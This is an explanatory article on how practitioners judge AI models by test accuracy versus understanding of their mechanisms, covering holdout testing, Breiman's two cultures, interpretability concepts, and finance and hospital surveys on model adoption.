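# How practitioners judge AI models by predictive accuracy versus understanding of their mechanisms

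## Judging a model by its test score and by how it works

An AI model is a rule that a computer derives from data. It turns an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of default or a diagnosis. Practitioners, the people who build, test, buy, approve or run AI models for work, have two broad standards for deciding whether a model is good enough. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model's outputs match the correct answers on data not used to train it. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowing which inputs and internal steps produce the outputs, well enough to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

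A model can be accurate without being easy to understand, or the reverse. Large neural networks read scans and answer questions with high accuracy, but nobody can write down the rule they follow. A ten-line lending scorecard takes a minute to read but may still misjudge applicants. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least twenty-five years over whether accuracy or understanding should come first, and the answer affects what a bank or hospital asks for before it uses a model.

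### The route to a score

In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to identify compounds containing chlorine without paying trained chemists to examine each one. It had 30,000 compounds of known structure, each with a mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Leo Breiman, then a consultant and later a professor of statistics at Berkeley, recalled in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that he divided them at random into 25,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. Two standard statistical methods worked poorly on spectra of varying length, so he used a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions. The algorithm chose the questions from a list of 1,500 based on known signs of chlorine. The tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

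Practitioners split their data into training and test sets because a flexible model can memorise its training answers, including the noise, and then fail on new cases. Statisticians call this overfitting, and practitioners cannot detect it from the model's score on the training set alone.

Most projects now add a tuning step between training and testing. Training methods have settings that the algorithm does not set itself, such as how many questions a decision tree may contain. Practitioners train many candidates with different settings, compare them on separate data called the validation set, and keep the one with the best score. The score comes from a metric, which turns the outputs and the correct answers into a single number. The simplest metric is the share of cases the model gets wrong. With little data, practitioners often use cross-validation, in which they train on nine tenths of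 the cases, score the model on the remaining tenth, repeat with other tenths and average the results. Last, they score the finished model on the *held-out test set*, which they keep apart from training and use only for this purpose.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with one scoring rule on which many teams compete. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this arrangement as the method the whole field depends on. Testing can also show that a model doesn't work well enough. Breiman once tried to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables, training on five years of records and testing on the next two. The model produced too many false alarms in the test, and he considered the project a failure.

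### What the score guarantees

Call a model's *true error* the share of cases it would get wrong across the whole population from which the test cases come. Nobody can observe it. The test error is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how bad the estimate can be. For one fixed model and n independent test cases,

$$P\big(|\text{test error}-\text{true error}|>t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

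The derivation in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) is short. Fix the model before looking at the test cases. Each case then contributes a 1 if the model is wrong and a 0 if it is right, the cases are independent of one another, and the inequality bounds how far an average of such numbers strays from its expected value. As *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out, anyone who picks two of the three quantities (confidence, number of cases, margin) can solve for the third. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

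$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 10,000 this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So a model that gets 8% of 10,000 test cases wrong has, with 95% confidence, a true error between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula applies equally to a scorecard and to a network with billions of parameters, because it doesn't refer to the inside of the model. A practitioner can therefore rely on a test without any theory of how the model works. Guarantees based on the training data are far weaker, because a model fitted to a set of cases is not independent of them. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives a classical bound of this kind for linear classifiers, which must cover every rule the training might have picked. For a linear rule with 20 inputs and 10,000 training cases, the bound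 gives a margin of about 37 points.

Suppose a team tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 test cases and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of the thousand scores is off by more than t is at most a thousand times the chance for a single model. The 2 in the formula becomes 2,000, and the 95% margin grows only from 1.4 to about 2.3 points, provided the team chose which thousand models to try without regard to how any of them did on the test.

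Teams seldom choose all their models in advance. They look at the scores and design the next model accordingly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that with n test cases, the error of the estimates grows like √(log k / n) for k models chosen in advance, while a simple strategy that reacts to earlier scores can raise it to the order of √(k/n). For example, suppose 1,000 models answer yes or no at random, and those that beat 50% on a test of 10,000 cases are combined by majority vote. The vote will score about 57% on that test but 50% on fresh data, because it combines chance successes specific to the test set.

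Reusing a test set appears to invalidate its statistical guarantee, according to Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to reuse one more safely, and competitions commonly keep a second test set secret and use it to pick the final winner. Everyday practice is less strict. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac admitted that people in industry and academia sometimes look at the test sample while tinkering with a model, which biases the result.

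Reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than theory allows, at least on large image benchmarks. Researchers had reused the test images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for most of a decade when another group built a new test set by the same procedure. Scores fell on the new set, but newer models still beat older ones, which heavy overfitting to the old test would not have produced. Mania and colleagues partly explain this result by showing that models make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on an image 85% of the time on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing many similar models therefore gives fewer chances for one to score well by luck than testing the same number of independent models. This is reassuring for similar models tested on 50,000 images, but much less so for a hospital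 that tunes a model against data from a few hundred patients.

The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the test cases. The formula does not account for the effect of a *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use. Hoadley remarked that a test sample is meant to represent future customers but is usually a random sample of current ones, and "things do change". His company monitored its models' performance over time and rebuilt some core products every 18 to 24 months. The formula also does not distinguish a model that has found a lasting relationship from one that relies on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the test data but has no lasting connection with it. Many models may also score equally well on the test yet behave differently elsewhere, which is called *underspecification*.

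The metric used to judge a model has to match the goal. In Hoadley's example of card fraud, a bank's staff can check only 0.5% of transactions, so the bank wants the model that saves the most money on the transactions it flags, which may not be the model with the fewest misclassifications. A score also needs a baseline. Breiman discusses a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard method, misclassified 17.4% of the patients in cross-validation, only 3.2 percentage points better than the 20.6% error rate from predicting survival for everyone.

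### Three things people call understanding

Suppose a bank buys a credit model and tells its regulator that it understands the model. The bank could mean that its staff have mechanistic understanding in the sense above. They would know which facts about an applicant the model uses, how it combines them, and therefore how it would treat an applicant unlike any in the test data.

It could mean that the software gives a reason for each decision, such as that the applicant's debts were too high. That reason may be useful to the person refused, but it may also be inaccurate, and even an accurate reason doesn't show what the model would do with the next applicant.

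The bank could also mean that it has the supplier's documents on the training data, test results and intended use. These help a buyer check the conditions under which the test score applies, but they can be complete even if nobody, including the supplier, knows how the model reaches its outputs. In surveys and procurement rules, "explainability" or "transparency" can mean any of the three, and meeting one requirement is not evidence of meeting the others.

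An *interpretable model* is simple enough by design for a person to follow its whole decision rule. A credit scorecard, for example, sorts each of the applicant's characteristics into a band, assigns points for that band, and adds up the points. A *black box* is a model whose decision rule people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple scorecard is a black box to an applicant who is not allowed to see it.

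A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. One early method shuffles the values of one input across the test cases, so that patients get each other's blood results, and measures how much the error rises. If the error hardly rises, the model made little use of that input or could get the same information from another. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts.

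### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known statement of the dispute over which standard should come first is the paper in which Breiman told the chlorine story. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, to which he assigned 98% of the profession, assumes that nature produced the data by a process of a known form, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. Its members estimate the weights and interpret them as facts about the world. The algorithmic culture, the other 2%, treats the process as unknown, looks for any procedure that predicts well, and judges it on test data.

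Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and describe nature's only if the model resembles nature, which statisticians rarely checked well. In a simulation with seven inputs, the standard checks of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Worse, many models usually fit about equally well. Choosing the best five inputs out of 30 means comparing about 140,000 equations, and many of these may have errors within 1% of the lowest while differing on which inputs are important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* is all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best one's.

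Breiman offered the random forest, a collection of many decision trees that vote, as an alternative. On a letter-recognition task, a single tree got 12.4% of test cases wrong and a forest got 3.4% wrong. On a diabetes data set, the error rate fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

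Readers often overlook that Breiman wanted information about the world and thought accurate black boxes were a better source of it. On the hepatitis data, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a random forest had 12.3%. Judged by the regression's weights, variables 7 and 11 mattered most, yet a regression on those two alone got 22.9% of cases wrong, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then shuffled each variable's values to see how much the forest's error rose. This method picked out variables 12 and 17, and a forest given either one alone got 14.3% wrong. The demonstration is small, since five percentage points of error on 155 patients is about eight people. Breiman also conceded in his rejoinder that the "importance" of a variable had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

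In one of several replies the journal printed, the Oxford statistician David Cox accepted somewhat reluctantly that a purely empirical black box is sometimes better, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood warning. But he said much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those that produced the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10% less. He thought answers to such questions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

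Breiman quoted the passage and agreed with it. He answered Hoadley's point about changing populations by saying that the modeller should gather data in the new setting and refit. That works for a lender whose customers change gradually, but not for Cox's X-ray question, because the new setting does not exist yet and cannot supply a test set. Breiman and Cox were closer on this than the tone of their exchange suggests, and in practice they disagreed about how many problems are like Cox's.

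Bradley Efron of Stanford objected on other grounds, writing that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office only needs a system that reads handwritten addresses, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also distrusted rankings of methods. He argued that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them. Breiman answered that science generally moves from simple to complex models, as physics did from Newton to relativity, and still extracts usable information from the complex ones. Two decades later, Robert Kass still held in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had mischaracterised science as a whole by focusing on one component, prediction.

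### Explaining the world and predicting it

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argued that the two aims call for different models even when the data are the same. By explanatory modelling she means using statistics to test a claim about causes, and by predictive modelling, producing good outputs for new cases. The arithmetic behind her argument splits a model's expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

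$$\text{expected error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise remains even with the correct model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating its parameters from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different estimates. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove bias, because a model of the wrong form misdescribes the causes, while someone who wants to predict cares about the total error. If an input has a small effect, estimating its weight from a few dozen cases can add more variance than leaving it out adds bias, in which case the model that omits it predicts better despite having the wrong form.

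The choice of inputs also depends on whether the goal is to explain or to predict. The barrel helps explain why a wine turned out as it did, but it is no use for a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine.

Shmueli found that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. She cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which turned up 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of them had built or tested a predictive model properly. In her other examples too, researchers inferred predictive power from how well a model fit the data used to build it. She recommended treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and reporting both. Ptolemy's astronomy has little explanatory power, but it predicted well enough for sailors to navigate by it for centuries.

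Her "explanation" concerns the world, while practitioners who ask to understand a model usually mean the model itself. A person can follow every step of a lending scorecard without learning what causes default. Breiman had made the same distinction when he described two black boxes, nature's and the statistician's. Opening the statistician's box, the model, is enough to find out how it will treat an unusual applicant, but judging whether the relationship it relies on will hold in a recession also requires some knowledge of nature's box.

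### The charge of alchemy

By 2017 most machine learning researchers judged models by predictive accuracy, and criticism of this approach came from within the field. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award for an older paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. In their acceptance talk, they said that machine learning had become alchemy because it produced results by methods that its practitioners did not understand. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a widely used step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. They said that it works amazingly well but that nobody knows why.

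In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He replied that useful devices have nearly always come before the theory of them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Because there was no mathematical guarantee that training neural networks would succeed, researchers dropped them for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked, and used weaker methods that they could prove theorems about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

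The history is a fair warning against rejecting a method because no theorem supports it, but by rigour Rahimi and Recht mainly meant better experiments, of the controlled kind physicists run. They explained this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), where they also said that "alchemy" was no insult. They objected to a field in which experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks and "because it worked" counted as a justification. They withdrew one of their examples after a colleague traced it to a software bug, but kept others in which changing only the order in which a computer adds numbers made training produce a very different result.

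Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed working habits to address the complaint. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see which matter, and running basic sanity tests on its results. Rahimi was worried about systems with more at stake and did not think every product needed this. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he had written. He wanted to understand training methods in general, but even a full account of why batch normalisation helps would not explain why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant.

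### Predictive and descriptive accuracy

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes both standards as kinds of accuracy. Someone who wants to learn from a model can go wrong in two ways. The model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data, which is a failure of *predictive accuracy*. Or people's account of the model may poorly approximate what the model does, which is a failure of *descriptive accuracy*, defined as the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships the model has learned. For a post-hoc explanation, descriptive accuracy is the same as faithfulness.

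A model must predict accurately, and the explanation of how it works must be faithful, before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about the world. The weights of Breiman's logistic regression were easy to read, but the model predicted barely better than assuming that everyone would survive. An excellent image classifier predicts well, but a convincing explanation of it is no use if it misdescribes how the classifier works. Murdoch and colleagues also require an explanation to be relevant to its audience, since a doctor with one patient needs different information from an engineer who is checking a classifier for racial bias. They require stability too, so nobody should interpret a model that changes a great deal when a small part of its training data is removed.

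Practitioners can raise descriptive accuracy in two ways. They can restrict the model in advance to a few inputs or a short list of rules, which makes the description reliable but may make the predictions less accurate, by an amount that depends on the problem. Or they can train whichever model predicts best and apply an explanation method afterwards, which leaves the predictions unchanged, but the description may be wrong. The description is also harder to check than a prediction, because a test set comes with correct answers, while nobody has a correct account of what a large neural network computes to compare the description with.

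## What surveys say about organisations' priorities

Organisations seldom publish how they weigh predictive accuracy against understanding when they choose a model, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Two 2026 surveys in finance seem to contradict each other. In one, 63% of bank executives said they would consider a less transparent model if it performed better. In the other, 71% of finance leaders said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate but could not explain its answers.

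### Two finance surveys

The 63% figure comes from FT Longitude, a research business in the Financial Times group. It surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Microsoft and the data-analysis software company SAS sponsored the research. SAS announced the results on 22 October in a press release, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026).

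*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the choice the executives faced. Nearly two thirds (63%) were willing to choose a black box over an explainable model if the black box did better on "performance, returns or liquidity". EconoTimes writes that they "would consider" less transparent AI, while a German press release from SAS (2026) describes them as deploying it. An executive may consider a black box and still reject it after the bank's risk staff have reviewed it, so the safest reading is that 63% would consider one.

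All but one of the 300 banks already used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% of the executives expected AI to make such decisions autonomously, at scale, within five years. Far fewer had the controls a bank needs when it can't predict a model's behaviour from its decision rule. Only 19% monitored in real time for drift, the gradual change in data or performance that makes an old test score unreliable. Some 36% continuously retrained or updated their models, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits.

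If 63% of respondents would accept a black box and 81% lacked real-time monitoring, then at least 44% were in both groups. The lack of real-time monitoring matters less for lenders whose loans take months to go bad. But a bank that gives up understanding its model has to rely more on watching what the model does, and many of these banks were not well prepared to do that.

The research firm IDC produced the other survey for Sage, which sells accounting software. It covered more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers worldwide, and IDC's white paper is dated June 2026. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% would reject the unexplained tool even though it was 99% accurate. More than half of the organisations would pay extra for AI that showed more clearly how it reached decisions.

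Sage got the same percentage when it asked about suppliers: 71% of finance leaders said that a move to "glass box" design would strongly or critically raise a supplier's standing as a preferred partner. This is easier to agree to, because respondents don't have to give up accuracy or anything else.

### How one person could give both answers

At most 29% of Sage's respondents would have accepted the unexplained tool, while 63% of the bankers were open to a black box. Chance does not explain this gap. If both groups were random samples, the 95% margins of error would be about 2 percentage points for the 2,000 finance leaders and 5.5 points for the 300 bankers. Business surveys rarely draw random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the gap is at least 34 points.

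If the same people had answered both questions in these proportions, at least 34% of them would have accepted the black box in one survey and rejected the unexplained tool in the other, though these answers do not necessarily contradict each other.

A finance director who would give up at most three percentage points of accuracy for an explanation could side with the majority in both surveys. She would choose a black box that beat the explainable model by five points, but she would choose an explainable model that was 97% accurate over a black box that was 99% accurate. FT Longitude's question, as Gibson reports it, didn't specify the size of the improvement, and Sage's question gave the tool's accuracy but no alternative to compare it with. She could easily imagine a large gain in accuracy when answering one question and a small loss when answering the other.

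A survey could measure a practitioner's priorities by stating the accuracy of two models, only one of which can be explained, and varying the difference until the practitioner switched models. A single percentage of people who accept or reject a model doesn't show that switching point, because it reflects both how much people value an explanation and how much accuracy they think they would lose to get one.

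The bankers' question also covered more than accuracy. "Returns" and "liquidity" are financial results, and a model can improve them without predicting more cases correctly, as in Bruce Hoadley's example of card fraud, so some of the 63% may have been thinking about profit. Their answers are evidence that bankers would give up transparency for something valuable, but not necessarily that they put predictive accuracy first.

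A bookkeeping tool with the 99% accuracy in Sage's question would get about 100 invoices wrong in a batch of 10,000, with nothing to mark which ones. Whoever signs the accounts must either check every invoice or accept the errors. Checking is much faster if the tool shows the document behind each entry. Finance staff in Sage's survey spent nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs, so an explanation could save them a lot of time even if they had no interest in how the model worked.

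A lending model that predicts repayment for everyone is 99% accurate if one borrower in a hundred defaults, so 99% accuracy may be no achievement in lending. Sage's respondents presumably judged the figure against whatever task they had in mind.

The two groups are also responsible for different things. A bank's credit executives manage thousands of loans, and a model that is wrong about some applicants can still pay for itself across the portfolio. A company's finance chief may have to defend a single number to an auditor. Aaron Harris, Sage's chief technology officer, said of the results, "In finance, almost right has always been wrong." That describes bookkeeping reasonably well but credit risk poorly, because every lender expects some losses.

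"Explain" also meant different things in the two surveys. The bankers' survey contrasted an explainable model with one whose decisions were largely opaque. Davison describes Sage's glass box as a system that shows users the reasoning, sources and logic behind a recommendation. An accounting assistant could meet much of that description by citing the invoice it used and listing its calculations, even if nobody knew how its neural network worked. Most of the demand in Sage's survey was therefore for reasons and records that a person can check, which is weak evidence of demand for mechanistic understanding.

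Even the demand for reasons does not require that they reflect how the tool reached its answer. A tool that gives a fluent but wrong account appears to meet the demand. Respondents who would reject a tool that gives no reasons might accept this one, and they would be worse off if the account persuaded them to skip a check.

Both sponsors sell products that the results help to advertise. SAS's *AI governance software you can trust* markets software for documenting and monitoring models. On 8 October, two weeks before publishing the bankers' survey, SAS announced that its governance product AI Navigator was available on Microsoft's online marketplace. In the survey, bankers wanted black boxes but lacked controls, which is the problem such a product is meant to solve. Sage benefits if customers believe that accuracy alone is not enough, because Harris is promoting "trust infrastructure" as what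 will decide the next stage of competition in AI.

Sponsors can legitimately influence a survey by choosing the questions and the headline, so none of this means that either company altered its data. In September, SAS published a release whose headline said banks were ahead in AI governance. A month later, it stressed how far banks' governance lagged behind their use of AI. Both can be true, since banks may be better prepared than other industries and still be badly prepared. But someone who read only one of the releases would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

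### What UK financial firms report doing

Regulators have asked more about practice. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise UK financial firms, have jointly surveyed firms about AI roughly every two years since 2019. The regulators have no software to sell, but firms answering their own supervisors have a reason to appear in control of their AI.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (21 November 2024) reports survey results from 118 firms. Fifty were UK banks, and most of the rest were insurers or international banks. Three quarters of the firms were using AI, and another 10% planned to within three years.

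The regulators asked those firms how well they understood the AI technologies they used. Of about 100 firms, 46% reported partial understanding and 34% complete understanding, a difference of roughly a dozen firms. The regulators attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own.

It is hard to know what the 34% meant by "complete". A lender that uses only scorecards could fairly claim to understand every step, but nobody could claim that level of mechanistic understanding for a large language model, and the use of such models was already spreading. Some firms probably meant that they knew what a system was for, what data went into it and how often it was wrong. The regulators asked firms to judge their own understanding and did not test it.

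The mix of models gives more reason to think the claim is overstated. Gradient boosting was by far the most common type, at 32% of all reported uses, followed by transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, at 10%. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees in sequence, training each one to correct the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one of the trees, but a typical model has hundreds, and following the combined rule is about as hard as following a random forest, a type of model that Leo Breiman gave an F for interpretability.

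Among firms using AI, 81% applied at least one explanation method to models like these, and more than half applied three or more. The most common, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions overall. Breiman's shuffling of patients' values is one way to produce such a ranking.

The next most popular, at 64%, was Shapley additive explanations, which divide a single prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model with only two inputs, debt and income, predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 24% for one particular applicant. The method works out what the model would predict from only some of the inputs. Suppose that is 18% from this applicant's debt alone and 12% from the income alone. Debt then adds 8 points if it comes first (from 10 to 18) and 12 points if it comes second (from 12 to 24), for an average of 10.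 Income adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4. The two averages add up to the full 14-point difference.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software uses shortcuts in the calculation or estimates the answer from a sample. The result may help a lender to tell this applicant that debt raised the predicted risk most. The lender cannot use it to work out how far the prediction would fall if the applicant paid off half the debt.

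Accuracy checks were slightly more common than explanation methods. Of the firms using AI, 88% reported monitoring their models with measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a fraud model, precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags. Among the same firms, 72% tracked robustness and stability, meaning roughly whether a model keeps working when conditions change.

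The difference between 88% and 81% is about six firms, and most firms evidently did both, so the figures should not be read as a ranking. Many firms chose a type of model known for predicting well, measured how well it predicted, and used separate tools to explain it. That is close to Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first and look for the reasons afterwards, although the survey did not record the order in which any firm made its decisions.

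The figures also do not show which models firms used explanation methods on. A firm counted among the 81% if it used such a method anywhere, so it could explain a minor marketing model and leave its main credit model unexplained.

Firms did regard a lack of explanation as an obstacle. When asked what held back their use of AI, apart from regulation, 16% named appropriate transparency and explainability as a large constraint, 38% as a medium one and 25% as a small one. Two constraints ranked slightly higher: safety and robustness, and a shortage of skilled staff, which 25% of firms called a large constraint. So the need for explanation was slowing some projects, but the survey did not measure how many it had stopped.

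### The growth of bought-in models

Two years later the regulators repeated the survey, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) appeared on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. This time the regulators asked a more specific question about the systems firms had built and those they had bought.

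In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of systems from third parties. For third-party systems, 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts.

Such assurances provide understanding in the form of documents. A contract can also promise payment if something goes wrong, which determines who bears the loss but does not help anyone predict how the model will treat an unusual customer.

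Firms also relied more on third parties for their most important uses of AI. The regulators ask each firm to rate the materiality of its AI systems. A high rating depends on factors such as the number of customers or amount of money involved, the system's influence on business decisions, and its possible effect on the firm's solvency.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
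| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

The share in the last row fell because the number of high-materiality systems rose more slowly than the total, as Wraight notes. If so, the increase in the third-party share of these systems from 35% to 53% implies that the number from outside suppliers grew by about half or more.

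Some of that increase may come from a change in who answered. DIGIT reports the regulators' own warning that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons between years. The comparison between built and bought systems is more reliable because it comes from a single survey.

The kind of AI had also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026. In 2024 the nearest category, foundation models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks), accounted for 17% of uses. The 2024 finding that gradient boosting was the most common type is therefore probably out of date for firms' AI as a whole, though it may still hold for credit scoring and fraud detection. Shapley-type explanation methods suit models with a few dozen named inputs, but they are less useful for explaining what a chatbot writes about a customer's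 complaint.

Some 34% of firms named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, just behind security and operational resilience at 40%. Applying model risk management to suppliers' models was difficult for 54%. In model risk management, a bank tests a model before use, sets limits on it and reviews it later. These procedures depend on the bank's staff being able to examine the model, or at least test it freely, which a supplier may not allow.

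New UK rules on critical suppliers address a different part of this problem: whether suppliers' services keep running. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to begin overseeing the resilience of their services in July 2026. A resilient service can still run a model whose decisions its customers do not understand, and financial firms are still responsible for their own checks on what they buy.

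The regulators' surveys make the 63% in FT Longitude's survey less surprising. Many UK firms already run models they only partly understand, and they are buying more of them for important work. Their choices are better evidence of the compromises they will accept than of what they value, so they do not establish a preference for opaque models. A firm may buy a system because it lacks the staff to build one or because the supplier is cheaper, and accept that it will know less about how the system works.

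### Hospitals and the public

Hospitals buy many of their models too. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey. Most hospitals used predictive models, for instance to identify patients whose condition might worsen, and most of those hospitals had models from the supplier of their electronic health records.

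The study looked at whether hospitals had tested their models on data from their own health system. Local tests matter because the supplier's score comes from other hospitals' patients, who may be older, sicker or treated differently. More hospitals had tested locally for accuracy than for bias, and a substantial minority of those using models had not tested accuracy locally. Hospitals that developed their own models or had healthier finances were more likely to run local tests.

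This resembles the British pattern, in which firms know most about what they build. It also suggests that organisations don't always choose between accuracy and understanding. A hospital that neither examines how a bought model works nor tests it on its own patients is trusting the supplier on both. Even a hospital that tested locally for accuracy and bias may not have known how the model reached its predictions.

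Research on the general public helps explain how people can endorse understanding and then choose accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies with people who were not AI experts. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable across many applications, and considered this more important when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, even under those conditions.

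People valued both explanation and accuracy more when the stakes were high. A patient waiting for a transplant wants to know why an algorithm put someone else ahead, and also wants the algorithm to be right. Respondents will strongly support explanation if asked only whether it is important, but may support it much less if asked to give up some accuracy for it.

These studies predate the release of ChatGPT, and their participants were neither buying models nor answering for the results. They are better evidence of how the form of a question affects the answer than of what a bank or hospital would choose in 2026. Sage's question mentions accuracy as well as explanation, but its respondents did not have to give up a more accurate option to get an explanation, as participants in the trade-off studies did.

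### What surveys cannot measure

Survey respondents may not know about every model their organisation uses. In FT Longitude's survey, 92% of respondents reported at least one model that staff had developed or were using outside the bank's formal governance. On average, they estimated the share of such models at 20%. An executive who describes the bank's standards may therefore be describing only the models that go through the official process.

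Some percentages are also shares of systems, while others are shares of firms. In the 2026 UK survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems reported, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. The finding that third parties supply 53% of important systems may therefore depend heavily on a few large institutions. A small lender counts as much as a global bank in the finding that 24% of respondents have deep knowledge of bought-in systems.

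Self-reported understanding is even harder to interpret, because people can be sincerely wrong about how well they understand something. An examiner could test understanding directly by changing one or two facts in each of ten real loan applications and asking the bank's staff to predict the model's new output before running it. Staff who understand the model's mechanisms should do well even on unusual applications. A bank that reported "partial understanding" could pass this test while one that reported "complete understanding" in good faith failed it.

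Having a tool is a similarly weak measure of a firm's priorities. The 81% of AI-using firms that applied explanation methods in 2024 may have used them to find faults, satisfy a regulator or reassure a manager. Better evidence would be how often a firm rejected its most accurate model because nobody could explain it, and how much accuracy it gave up. A firm that has never done so may still care about understanding, since it may never have faced the choice.

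A survey percentage doesn't show whether a bank wants explanations because the law requires them or because an earlier model failed. Interviews are better suited to finding such reasons, because an interviewer can ask about a particular model and who had to approve it.

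## How practitioners explain their priorities

In research interviews about their models, people in finance mostly describe conditions that a model must meet before their firm will use it. The model must be accurate enough, be approved, and make sense to staff with no training in data science.

### Twenty finance professionals rank five priorities

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. Ten worked at banks, two at development banks, five at companies that sell AI, and three at consultancies or an electronic-money firm. All had at least six months' direct experience with an AI system. The interviewers asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and explain the order.

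Evite and colleagues concluded that accuracy and compliance are preconditions. Firms see a system that lacks either as a liability, however transparent it is. Ease of understanding then determines whether people adopt the system, and cost and speed limit what is feasible.

Participants who gave accuracy high priority mostly talked about trust. A senior manager at one bank said that a client who got an inaccurate answer "would never use the tool again". Their definition of accuracy depended on the system. For credit scoring and monitoring suspicious payments, they meant few false alarms, few missed cases and stable results from quarter to quarter. For an assistant that answers questions from the bank's documents, they meant that the language model drew its answers from the documents instead of making them up.

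A project manager at another bank ranked accuracy lower because, he said, the models his bank was allowed to use were so stable and predictable that accuracy was a "solved problem". One participant ranked compliance first because it was "a given anyhow", while others ranked it low for the same reason. If every model on the shortlist is accurate enough and compliant, neither quality helps anyone choose between them, and a person can reasonably rank either one first or last.

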